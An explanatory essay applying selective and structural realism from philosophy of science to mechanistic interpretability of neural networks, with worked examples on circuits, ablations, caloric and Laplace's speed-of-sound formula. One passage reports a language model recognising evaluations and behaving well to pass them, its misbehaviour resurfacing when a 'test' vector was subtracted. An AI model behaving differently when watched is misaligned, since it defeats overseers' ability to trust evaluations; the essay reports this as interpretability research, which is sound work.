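# Selective and structural realism about mechanistic explanations of neural networks

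## What a mechanistic explanation of a network claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing the mechanisms inside it. Such explanations are needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have published explanations of how particular networks detect curves, add numbers, or choose the right name to finish a sentence. Other researchers then revise those explanations, and sometimes reject them. Kästner and Crook expect this in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, and compare the work to the life sciences, where it can take several attempts to reach a reasonably stable account of a mechanism.

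Anyone who reads a mechanistic explanation of a network has to decide how much of it to believe. Philosophers of science have long faced the same decision about physics and chemistry, where new theories have replaced very successful old ones, and two of their answers also apply to networks. Selective realism is the view that one should believe only the parts of an explanation that its successes depended on. Structural realism is the view that one should believe only the relations an explanation describes, and not its account of the things related. Applying either view requires dividing an explanation into parts, which requires some vocabulary.

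### Parts of a network, and experiments on them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from the activations of earlier neurons. The weights determine how much each earlier neuron counts. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

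Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted mix of information from other tokens and adds the result to that token's list. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, work on one token at a time. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that heads are convenient to study because a model has far fewer heads than neurons. However, they also note that a single head usually has several jobs, and that when an experimenter disables one head, others sometimes compensate.

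Neurons are hard to label because the same neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and single digits. Researchers therefore tend to look for features instead. A feature is a unit of representation inside the network, usually a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a fixed weighting of many neurons. One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

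A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Circuits can be small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit of 11 neurons for predicting the word "eat" in a transformer built as a test bed for this kind of research. The word kept 95% of its original probability when every neuron outside the circuit was set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were set to zero.

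Setting neurons to zero is one form of ablation, which means replacing part of a network's internal state with a value that carries no information about the current input, to see how the output changes. The choice of value matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that zeros can push a network into states it never normally enters, so that the damage has little to do with the component's normal function. An average over many inputs is less disruptive, but it can be just as unnatural. If the activations lie on a circle, for example, their average lies at the centre, where no real activation falls. A third option is to use the activation from another input.

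An interchange intervention tests what a proposed explanation predicts about a network's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the method as running the network on a base input while giving part of its internal state the value it has on a source input. Suppose a network outputs the sum of three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal in a group of neurons, and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. On the source input (4, 5, 7), the subtotal is 9. The experimenter then runs the base input again, replacing the values of those neurons with their values from the source run. If the proposal is right, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons hold only the first number, it should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they hold the sum of the last two, it should be 1 + 12 = 13. Setting the neurons to zero would have shown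 that they matter, but would not have separated these hypotheses as cleanly.

Even a long run of correct predictions is not proof. *PLOT* (2026) notes that success supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs of inputs tested. The test also assumes an alignment map, the function that specifies which internal states of the network correspond to which variables of the proposed algorithm.

### Three levels of claim

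In an invented example, a language model reads "The letters in the drawer" and continues with "are", not "is". The proposed explanation is that head 3 in layer 5 copies the subject's grammatical number from "letters" to the last word. A direction in the activations there stands for "the subject is plural". Neuron 812 in layer 9 responds to that direction and raises the probability of "are".

Those three sentences contain different kinds of claims. The claims that head 3 does the copying and neuron 812 does the raising are implementation claims, which are about the jobs that particular neurons, heads, connections or weights do. The claim that the direction stands for a plural subject is a representational claim, which is about what an internal state means. A high-level causal structure underlies both. It consists of the steps of the computation and how they depend on one another, regardless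 of which parts carry them out. Here the model first works out the number of the subject and then picks the verb to match, so swapping "drawer" for "drawers" should change nothing. Someone who had never heard of attention heads could understand and test the claim about this structure.

Published explanations can be divided in the same way. Kästner and Crook describe work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The implementation claims concern a group of neurons across five early layers, with about 50,000 weights and other parameters in total. The representational claim is that certain neurons stand for curves. The team used artificial images that varied the fill and colour of the curves to exclude the rival hypothesis that these neurons stood for a handful of specific curved objects. The claim about causal structure is that edge detectors feed line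 detectors, which feed curve detectors. The team then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that structure, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This is fairly good evidence that the structure can detect curves without the exact weights found in training.

The split resembles one that David Marr (1982) drew in the study of vision. He argued that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels, and used a cash register as the example. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because the rules for a fair bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference, define addition. The middle level is how the device computes this, using a representation, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level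 is the physical device, which may differ even when the algorithm is the same, as with a cash register and a child using a pencil.

Marr's levels match the three kinds of claim imperfectly. His top level mostly describes the behaviour that needs explaining, which rival explanations of a network usually agree about. His middle level covers both representational claims and claims about causal structure. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide it the same way, into "semantic" interpretation (what a network represents) and "algorithmic" interpretation (what operations it performs on those representations). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) puts artificial neurons at the bottom level, which is reasonable but a little loose, since the same neurons and weights can run on quite different chips. Marr's earlier four-level scheme, in *From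 Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), fits better because it distinguishes committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms from building those mechanisms in hardware. Implementation claims about networks concern the choice of mechanisms, not the hardware.

In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue for treating causal structure as a level of its own, even though every structure has to be built from some particular set of parts. They use an example from gene regulation. If X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal falls much lower. This holds over a broad range of conditions, whatever molecules X and Y are. Someone who knew only the molecules would have to work out each case separately.

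### Where the levels run together

Marr noted that the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation. For example, carrying digits works with Arabic numerals but not with Roman ones. So a researcher who gives up a representational claim may also have to give up part of the causal structure, and one can't assume that claims at different levels can be accepted or rejected independently.

Another problem is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that this thing represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. "This direction stands for a plural subject" contains a claim about each, and later work can refute one without refuting the other.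 It is therefore sensible to treat the location as a claim about implementation and the meaning as a claim about representation.

The direction's meaning is also ambiguous. In the invented example it might stand for "the subject is plural" or for "the coming verb is plural", and in the present tense these nearly always go together. Claims that a direction stands for something also vary in strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale, from the weakest, that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations, to the strongest, that the account predicts the results of interventions not used in fitting it. A network can contain information it doesn't use, so a representational claim in an explanation of behaviour has to mean more than the weakest level.

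"Works out whether the subject is singular or plural" is a single step in one description of a network and a whole mechanism in a finer one. Williams and colleagues stress that mechanisms nest inside mechanisms and that no one level of description is the mechanistic one. "High-level" therefore only means higher than some other level. Any comparison of levels risks favoring vague claims, because they are hard to refute. "The model uses grammar somehow" would survive almost any discovery about lower-level details, but it would deserve no credit for that, because a structural claim's survival is interesting only if the claim ruled something out.

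### What can happen to a claim

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes mechanistic explanation as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test these proposals. When a test fails, they must change either the division or the roles. Papers that announce a new explanation can differ greatly in what they change about the old one.

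Some revisions replace a claim with one that cannot be true alongside it. If the original claim is that head 3 does the copying, a replacement might be that head 1 in layer 6 does it and head 3 does none. Other revisions refine a claim by adding detail or narrowing its range, for example by specifying that head 3 does the copying only in statements and not in questions. Still others merely restate the claim in different vocabulary, leaving every prediction unchanged. A restatement can look quite different from the original, as in a case that Shi and colleagues use for another purpose. Two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both features. One researcher could report that the first neuron carries the difference of two quantities and the second their sum, up to a constant factor. Another could report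 two directions that carry one quantity each. The researchers would seem to disagree about what the network represents, but each description follows from the other by simple algebra.

To compare a later explanation with an earlier claim, we first restate the claim as a prediction about an experiment and specify the range of inputs and networks for which it was originally claimed to hold. We take both from the earlier explanation alone, at its own level of detail, so that nobody can weaken the claim afterwards. We then work out what the later explanation implies about the same experiment.

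- The claim is *kept* if the later explanation implies the same result over the whole of that range. New vocabulary makes no difference, provided that one can translate between the two.
- It is *kept as a special case* if the later explanation implies the same result over part of the range and states a condition that marks off the part, so that a reader could tell in advance whether a new input or network falls inside it.
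- It is *dropped* if the later explanation implies a different result, either throughout or in scattered cases that no stated condition picks out. Giving the job to a different component counts as dropping the claim that the first component did it.

If the later explanation implies nothing either way, there is no verdict to give. Silence about head 3 is not evidence against head 3.

Suppose a second team studies the model that read about the letters. They confirm that head 3 copies the number, so they keep that claim. They find that overwriting neuron 812 has no effect on the verb and that a different neuron does its job, so they drop the claim about neuron 812. The direction separates singular from plural subjects in the present tense, but not in "The letters fell", where the verb has the same form for both. The original explanation made this claim about all sentences, so they keep it as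 a special case that holds in the present tense. The verb still follows the subject whatever is in the drawer, so they also keep the causal structure.

A restatement keeps the earlier explanation's claim, a refinement keeps it in full or as a special case, and a replacement drops it. None of these changes shows that the later explanation is correct.

### Three ways to recur

A single later explanation is weak evidence, so it is natural to look for claims that recur. Different forms of recurrence help rule out different mistakes.

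Researchers with different hypotheses about the same trained network may all make the same claim in their explanations of it, but this can't be taken for granted. One behaviour can yield several distinct circuit descriptions, which Davies and Khakzar call perhaps the greatest challenge in the search for circuits. Where explanations do agree, it may be only because they share an assumption.

Recurrence across methods means that different tools, or different settings of one tool, support the same claim about the same network. This guards against artefacts of a single technique, but it can fail badly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applied about 7,500 defensible variants of the analysis to one model on one task. About 48% of them placed the behaviour in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. A researcher who ran only one variant would have had a definite answer and no sign that other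 variants disagreed.

To say that a mechanism recurs across separately trained networks is a further claim, about what training tends to produce. A mechanistic claim can be true of one network and no other. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of a transformer to predict the next step in short formal proofs, some with ordinary weights and some with a large share of the weights held at zero. They compared the circuits of an ordinary version and a version with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap in connections was low, sometimes close to chance. The overlap in attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

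Comparisons between networks also put implementation claims at a disadvantage, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, so "Head 3 does the copying" could hold in another network only by luck. Researchers have to match heads by what they do instead, and the claim then loses much of what made it a claim about implementation.

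That leaves two questions to ask about actual cases. Which claims last when researchers revise their explanations: those about the implementation, the representations or the causal structure? And is a claim's recurrence a reason to believe it, or might it recur because researchers share tools and habits of description?

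## Believing the whole explanation, or only that it is useful

The simplest views about what to believe treat all parts of an explanation alike. A full realist believes all of a successful mechanistic explanation, including its claims about particular heads and neurons. A pragmatist judges an explanation by how well it helps people predict and control the network, and doesn't believe it is the one true account. Both views come from an older debate about science in general.

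### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, is the idea that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including the parts that nobody can observe. The best-known argument for it goes back to a remark that Hilary Putnam made in 1975 and that *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* quotes: realism is the only philosophy that "does not make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

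1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new phenomena.
2. If those theories were very far from the truth, their success would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer a straightforward reason for the success to a miracle.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they describe, such as electrons, are real or close to it.

Satellite navigation, for example, depends on predictions from relativity, and it would be a strange coincidence if it worked while relativity was badly wrong.

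Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to networks twice, first with the network in place of the theory. A trained network makes accurate predictions about data that was not in its training set, on tasks from classifying images to playing Go. They argue that this would be miraculous if nothing inside the network corresponded, even roughly, to the things and regularities behind the data. So the network must contain representations of those things, and computations over those representations. They call the ideal description of these representations and computations the network's ur-explanation.

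In the second application, a researcher's explanation takes the place of the theory, and the network takes the place of the world. The premises are that the explanation is highly successful at predicting the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and that the activations it mentions really are representations. The second premise relies on three criteria from Jacqueline Harding. A direction represents "the subject is plural" only if it carries information about the subject's number, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can make the network mistake a singular subject for a plural one by altering the direction. It would be another miracle if an explanation met both conditions and was still badly wrong, so an explanation that meets them is probably close to the ur-explanation.

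This standard is much stricter than matching the network's outputs. Two programs can give the same sums even if one adds digit by digit and the other looks up the answers in a table. If the network adds digit by digit, only the first program would match it at every stage.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also build realism into their definition of the field. They require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning that the entities it names are real. In one of their examples of an explanation that fails, a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This describes a chain of causes, but the aether doesn't exist. Nobody can inspect a feature and see whether it is real in this sense, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the no-miracles argument to show that it is.

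### Where the argument is weakest

The usual objection to Putnam is the pessimistic induction, which is based on the many successful theories that scientists later gave up. A more immediate problem for networks is that Putnam's argument starts from extraordinary success, which relativity has but mechanistic explanations mostly don't. Leo Gao defends full reverse engineering, but his *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one example of an explanation that might be faithful layer by layer, an account of modular arithmetic by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023). They accept that some other explanations noticeably change a network's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation, and that the statistical tests in use may be much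 too weak. So even if Putnam's argument is sound, it covers few published explanations.

The argument can also involve the base rate fallacy. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate circuits for some behaviour and only one is right. The right one always passes a test, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of passing. About 50 wrong circuits will pass along with the right one, so a circuit that passes has only about a 1 in 51 chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann (2016) that avoids this fallacy. However, nobody has a good estimate of what share of candidate explanations of neural networks are true.

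The biggest gap in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is their conclusion that a network's ur-explanation is unique, which none of their premises supports. A network's success might show that something inside it tracks the world, but not that only one description of it is correct. If two explanations predict the activations equally well at every layer, the no-miracles argument supports both. This is a realistic concern because exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

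### Finding sentiment in a random network

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. According to the analysis, activity at some points in the salmon's brain predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the fact that some would pass by chance.

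Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar experiment on the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, so that it contained nothing learned from language, and passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and several of these directions correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the activations, also had some success on sentences not used in its training.

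Luck may explain some of the correlations, since about one in twenty unrelated directions will pass a 5% significance test. The probe probably succeeded because the information was already in the input. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn that whatever pattern "awful" produces tends to go with bad reviews.

An obvious remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones, and Méloux and colleagues tried this with 1,000 sentences and 20 random versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, although the later layers were trending upwards. This null result is weak evidence, because a layer can pass a 5% test only by beating all 20 random networks. They calculate the p-value as (1 + *k*)/21, where *k* is the number of random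 networks that score at least as well as the trained one, so the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 4.8%. When they repeated the comparison for parts of speech, the middle layers did pass, so the method doesn't reject everything.

With the random BERT, an interpretability method succeeds by its own standards without any learned mechanism behind the success, and the success can be explained without a miracle. This doesn't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because a probe tests only whether information is present, and they also require that the network use it. But testing by intervention doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes a learned mechanism either. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing causal abstraction methods, which do intervene on the network, can in general produce explanations of random networks too.

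### Accepting an explanation without believing it

The best-developed alternative to scientific realism is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen holds that science aims at truth only about what we can observe. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that all its predictions about observable things are true. An empirically adequate theory can still be false. Van Fraassen replied to Putnam that the success of current theories is no surprise, because scientists discard the ones that fail. The same seems true of circuits, since a researcher who tries several candidates will publish the one that passes the tests.

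Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel argue in *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence* that mechanistic explanation doesn't have to be realist, even though it is supposed to be about real parts. Philosophers such as Carl Craver distinguish "how-possibly" models, which are conjectures about parts that could produce a phenomenon, from "how-actually" models, which describe the parts that do produce it. In practice, though, Craver sorts the models by evidence. He counts Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as how-possibly because they had no evidence favouring it over other possible models. So a how-actually model is just the best-confirmed one, provided the evidence is good enough, and scientists can use it without believing it. If that's right, requiring explanations to name real entities gives researchers nothing to check beyond the evidence they already had.

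### What is left to be realist about

Constructive empiricism depends on a line between what we can and can't observe, which is hard to draw in a neural network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. This suggests an objection to the whole debate. Realism is about whether to believe in things we can't observe, but researchers can record these numbers directly and need no philosophical argument to believe in them.

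The numbers in a network's calculation aren't in dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that one can write out the entire calculation for any input, and that this trace amounts to a proof of the network's output for that input. But the trace doesn't show what any of the numbers are for. Researchers have to infer those roles, and they can get them wrong.

In the invented model that continues "The letters in the drawer" with "are", anyone with access can read off the activation of neuron 812 to as many decimal places as they like. The claim that this neuron raises the probability of "are" whenever the subject is plural goes well beyond such readings, because it covers sentences that nobody has run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible inputs of 20 tokens, so any experiment covers only a tiny share of them. When the second team overwrote neuron 812 and found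 no effect on the verb, they corrected a claim about its role and left all the earlier measurements unchanged.

Researchers also have to decide which parts to group together as a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues consider a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit containing only A passes the usual tests, and so does a circuit containing only B. The realist can reasonably reply that "either pathway is enough" is true, and that experimenters could establish it by disabling each pathway separately and then both. It is less clear what the realist should say about rival explanations that predict the same result for every experiment.

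### Pragmatism about networks

Méloux and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism that seeks the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. They reject this aim, and treat explanations as simplified stand-ins for the network. Before asking which explanation is best, one has to choose a range of questions (and how much each one matters), a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The expected error of an explanation *e* is then

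L(*e*) = E[ D( *q*(C), S<sub>e</sub>(*q*) ) ],

where the average is over the questions *q*, *q*(C) is the correct answer for the network, S<sub>e</sub>(*q*) is the answer that *e* predicts, and D measures the gap between them. A question might be how the output changes if one sets a particular head to zero. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, apart from variants that everyone agrees to treat as equivalent. They think that the most common tasks in the field fail this condition.

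This is closer to realism than it sounds. Méloux and colleagues think that once the task is fixed, there is an objective answer about which explanation is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. The two groups still disagree about the uniqueness claim, that a network also has one privileged explanation regardless of the task.

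Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is more about what to work on. The company's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and would instead measure progress by results on specific tasks. One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. The team had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

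Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the mechanism. Google DeepMind's team concludes that this partial understanding was enough.

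However, anyone who uses this result has to believe something about what the network represents internally, because the 8% figure is only informative if the vector mostly represents being tested. The team mentions that the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they doubt that this happened. They also use a small-scale version of the no-miracles argument when they recommend checking a hypothesis by predicting the effect of an intervention, and count a correct prediction as evidence that the understanding is real.

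### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

Gao replied within days, comparing pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. A proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding should help most when hypotheses are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone, for instance about whether a model is scheming. It should also carry over better to future models, whereas a fix that nobody understands can stop working without warning. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, adds that if researchers judge work by task scores, the work that survives will be whatever beat the simple baselines, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

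As evidence of progress, Gao cites a circuit from 2022 that needed more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in the older circuit has 64 channels). Gao acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the newer circuits come from models trained specially to be interpretable. A commenter on the post doubted that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a network with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it changes the answer. Gao accepts that the goal may be out of reach, but thinks the potential benefits justify pursuing it.

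Gao wants true explanations for practical reasons. A merely useful explanation has worked in the cases where people tried it, while a true one should keep working in cases they haven't tried. A pragmatist who cares about new inputs and new models therefore has a reason to care about truth too. But that is not yet a reason to believe every part of an explanation. The result with Sonnet 4.5 depended on what one vector represented, and it would have held regardless of what any particular head or neuron was doing.

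## Selective realism: believing the parts that earned the success

The best-known reason not to believe every part of a successful explanation comes from the history of science. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, referred to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine, phlogiston, and caloric, the fluid that many chemists once thought heat was.

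The pessimistic induction generalises from this list. If today's theories are roughly true, the old ones were badly wrong, because they posited things that don't exist. But the old theories succeeded. So success is a poor guide to truth, and the success of today's theories gives us little reason to believe them.

Realists usually start by shortening the list of successful theories that turned out to be false. Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, counts a theory as successful only if it makes novel predictions, since anyone can make a theory fit known facts by writing them into it. A prediction of a known fact can still be novel if nobody used that fact to build the theory, as when Newton's theory of gravity predicted the tides. Psillos also excludes theories from immature fields, which removes the theory of the four humours. But he accepts that the theories of caloric and the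 optical ether pass both tests, so realists need another reply.

Selective realists reply that the successes of these theories didn't depend on the parts that scientists later gave up. Laudan anticipated this reply. He argued that if a successful test supports only part of a theory, realists lose their reason to believe its deepest claims, which are the ones they care most about. That is a real loss, but it seems a small one for neural networks, since someone can learn a lot about a network without believing every claim about every head.

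### How to choose the parts

Philip Kitcher (1993) distinguishes working posits, which scientists refer to when they solve problems, from presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist if the solutions are to be true. His main example of a presuppositional posit is the ether. Critics usually call these posits idle. Psillos objects that if a success supports a piece of reasoning, it should also support whatever that reasoning presupposes, unless Kitcher can explain why not. Without such an explanation, Kitcher seems to be calling posits idle just because scientists later dropped them.

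Psillos proposes a more exact test, which Lyons (2009), in *Criteria for Attributing Predictive Responsibility in the Scientific Realism Debate*, sets out as three conditions. Suppose a theory contains a hypothesis H and some other hypotheses H′, and that A stands for the background assumptions. H is essential to a prediction P if:

1. H, H′ and A together imply P.
2. H′ and A alone don't imply P.
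3. No other available hypothesis that is consistent with H′ and A could replace H in the derivation, unless it is ad hoc.

The exception for ad hoc hypotheses is needed because otherwise one could always replace H with "P is true", and no hypothesis would ever be essential.

Anjan Chakravartty instead divides properties into detection properties, which are the causal properties that our instruments respond to, and auxiliary properties, which are whatever else a theory attributes to the same thing. Heat's power to warm a colder body is a detection property because thermometers respond to it, while being a fluid is an auxiliary property because no thermometer reading depends on it.

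Ian Hacking's entity realism holds that we should believe in electrons because physicists can manipulate them to investigate something else, for example by spraying them at a target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* pairs this view with antirealism about laws. The pairing makes sense, since someone could know how to spray electrons and still doubt most of the theory about them.

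Hacking's test is too easy to pass in a neural network. Experimenters can overwrite any activation, so every neuron passes, but nobody doubted that the neurons exist. Similarly, subtracting the "this is a test" vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations showed that the vector had an effect, but not what it stood for. Psillos's test is more useful here because it applies to claims, including claims about what a vector stands for.

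### Caloric and the speed of sound

Pierre-Simon Laplace's work on the speed of sound is a good case to try this on, since he explained a real phenomenon correctly while believing in caloric. The speed of sound depends on how sharply the pressure of air rises when something squeezes it:

u = √(dp/dρ),

where *p* is the pressure and ρ the density. Isaac Newton in effect assumed that the temperature stays constant, so that pressure is proportional to density and the formula becomes u = √(p/ρ). As Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, recounts, this gave Newton 979 feet per second, when the best experiments gave about 1,142. Newton made up most of the difference by supposing that particles of air fill a tenth of the distance and that sound crosses them instantly. He put the rest down to water vapour. This looks like an ad hoc repair, and later physicists dismissed it.

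Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), offered a better explanation, which we can divide into three claims:

- Compressing air warms it.
- The vibrations of a sound wave are too fast for this heat to escape.
- Heat is caloric, some of which lies hidden (or "latent") in expanded air and emerges when the air is compressed.

Warm air pushes back harder, so the pressure rises more sharply than Newton assumed. Laplace concluded that one should multiply Newton's speed by √γ, where γ is the specific heat of air at constant pressure divided by its specific heat at constant volume. (Specific heat is the heat needed to warm a fixed quantity of something by one degree.)

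Now delete the claims one at a time. Without the claim that compression warms air, there is no reason to correct Newton's formula. The same is true without the claim that the heat has no time to escape, because the air might then stay at a constant temperature. But the correction still follows without caloric. If no heat enters or leaves a gas, its pressure is proportional to ρ<sup>γ</sup>, so

dp/dρ = γp/ρ, and therefore u = √(γp/ρ).

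This derivation includes no claim about what heat is. Finn gives γ for air as 1.42. Laplace's figure for Newton's formula was 282.4 metres per second, and multiplying it by √1.42 gives 336.5, close to the 337.2 that members of the French Academy had measured.

Laplace's own estimate of γ is a more awkward case. He had no direct measurement in 1816, so he used an experiment by Delaroche and Bérard, which found that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat. With some assumptions about how much caloric air contains, this gave him γ = 36/24 = 1.5 and a speed of sound of about 345 metres per second. He thought this was close enough to the measured speed to prove his point. However, Finn explains that the experiment was faulty and that the 24% should have been 36%. The same reasoning would then have given γ = 1 and no correction.

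So caloric was idle in the derivation of the formula, but assumptions about caloric helped produce the number 345. Finn thinks that Laplace tailored his theory of heat to the faulty data, so a selective realist can refuse to count that number as a success. By 1822 Laplace had replaced that theory and then revised the replacement, and he fitted every version to the same measurement. The episode still shows that a claim can be idle for one prediction and working for another, so a selective realist has to apply the test to each prediction separately.

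Psillos thinks caloric was idle more generally, but Chang (2002) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell similarly judged that Laplace's theory of gases rested "entirely upon the materiality" of heat. Chang could be right about the caloric theory as a whole even if Psillos is right about the formula for sound. Chang also argues that a claim's survival doesn't prove it true, which would be a problem for selective realism even if every essential claim had survived.

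### Deleting claims from a circuit explanation

None of the works on neural networks consulted here argues for selective realism by name. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza writes that assigning functions to parts of a network involves both a "genuine commitment" to those functions and evidence that something in the network performs each of them. A selective realist could agree that something performs the function while doubting that it is the part the researchers named. Williams and colleagues are closer to pragmatism, since they would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

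The following procedure is therefore this reference's own application of Psillos's test:

1. List the explanation's claims, dividing them finely enough that one could be false while the others are true.
2. List its successful predictions, leaving out any result that the researchers used to build the explanation.
3. Delete one claim at a time and work out which predictions still follow from the rest.
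4. If a prediction no longer follows, look for a weaker or rival claim that would restore it.

Deleting a claim means no longer assuming it, which is different from ablating the component that the claim is about.

Take the invented model that continues "The letters in the drawer" with "are". Leaving head 3 aside, its explanation makes three claims:

- **Structure:** the model works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match.
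- **Direction:** a direction in layer 5 stands for "the subject is plural", and later layers read the subject's number from it.
- **Neuron:** neuron 812 in layer 9 responds to this direction and raises the probability of "are".

Suppose the team chose neuron 812 because it was active in sentences with plural subjects. That activity doesn't count as a successful prediction, because they used it to build the explanation. Three other predictions do count: that changing "drawer" to "drawers" leaves the verb as "are", that setting the direction to its value on "The letter in the drawer" changes the verb to "is", and that the direction separates singular from plural subjects for nouns the team hadn't tried.

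| Deleted claim | "Drawers" leaves the verb unchanged | Replacing the direction's value changes the verb | The direction sorts new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | No longer follows | No longer follows | Still follows |
| Direction | Still follows | No longer follows | No longer follows |
| Neuron | Still follows | Still follows | Still follows |

None of the predictions depends on the neuron claim, so their success is no reason to believe it. The first team would have seen from the table that nobody had really tested this claim, which the second team later refuted. This example is invented, so it can't show that the procedure works on real networks.

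The table covers only the first two of Psillos's conditions. Step 4 deals with the third, which is more demanding. Suppose the model matches the verb to the first noun in the sentence, and the direction stands for "the first noun is plural". All three predictions still follow, at least if the new nouns also came first in their sentences. This rival account is simple and isn't ad hoc, so the successful predictions don't support the claim that the model identifies the subject. They support only what the two accounts share: the model takes the number from "letters" and ignores "drawer". To support the stronger claim, the team could test the model on "Near the drawers, the letter". If the model continues with "is", the first-noun account is wrong.

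The team also can't use the procedure to learn how far a working claim extends. The direction claim turned out to hold only in the present tense. The first team's successes all came from present-tense sentences, so those successes didn't support the claim for any other tense. Deleting the claim would not have revealed this limit, because the predictions did need some version of it.

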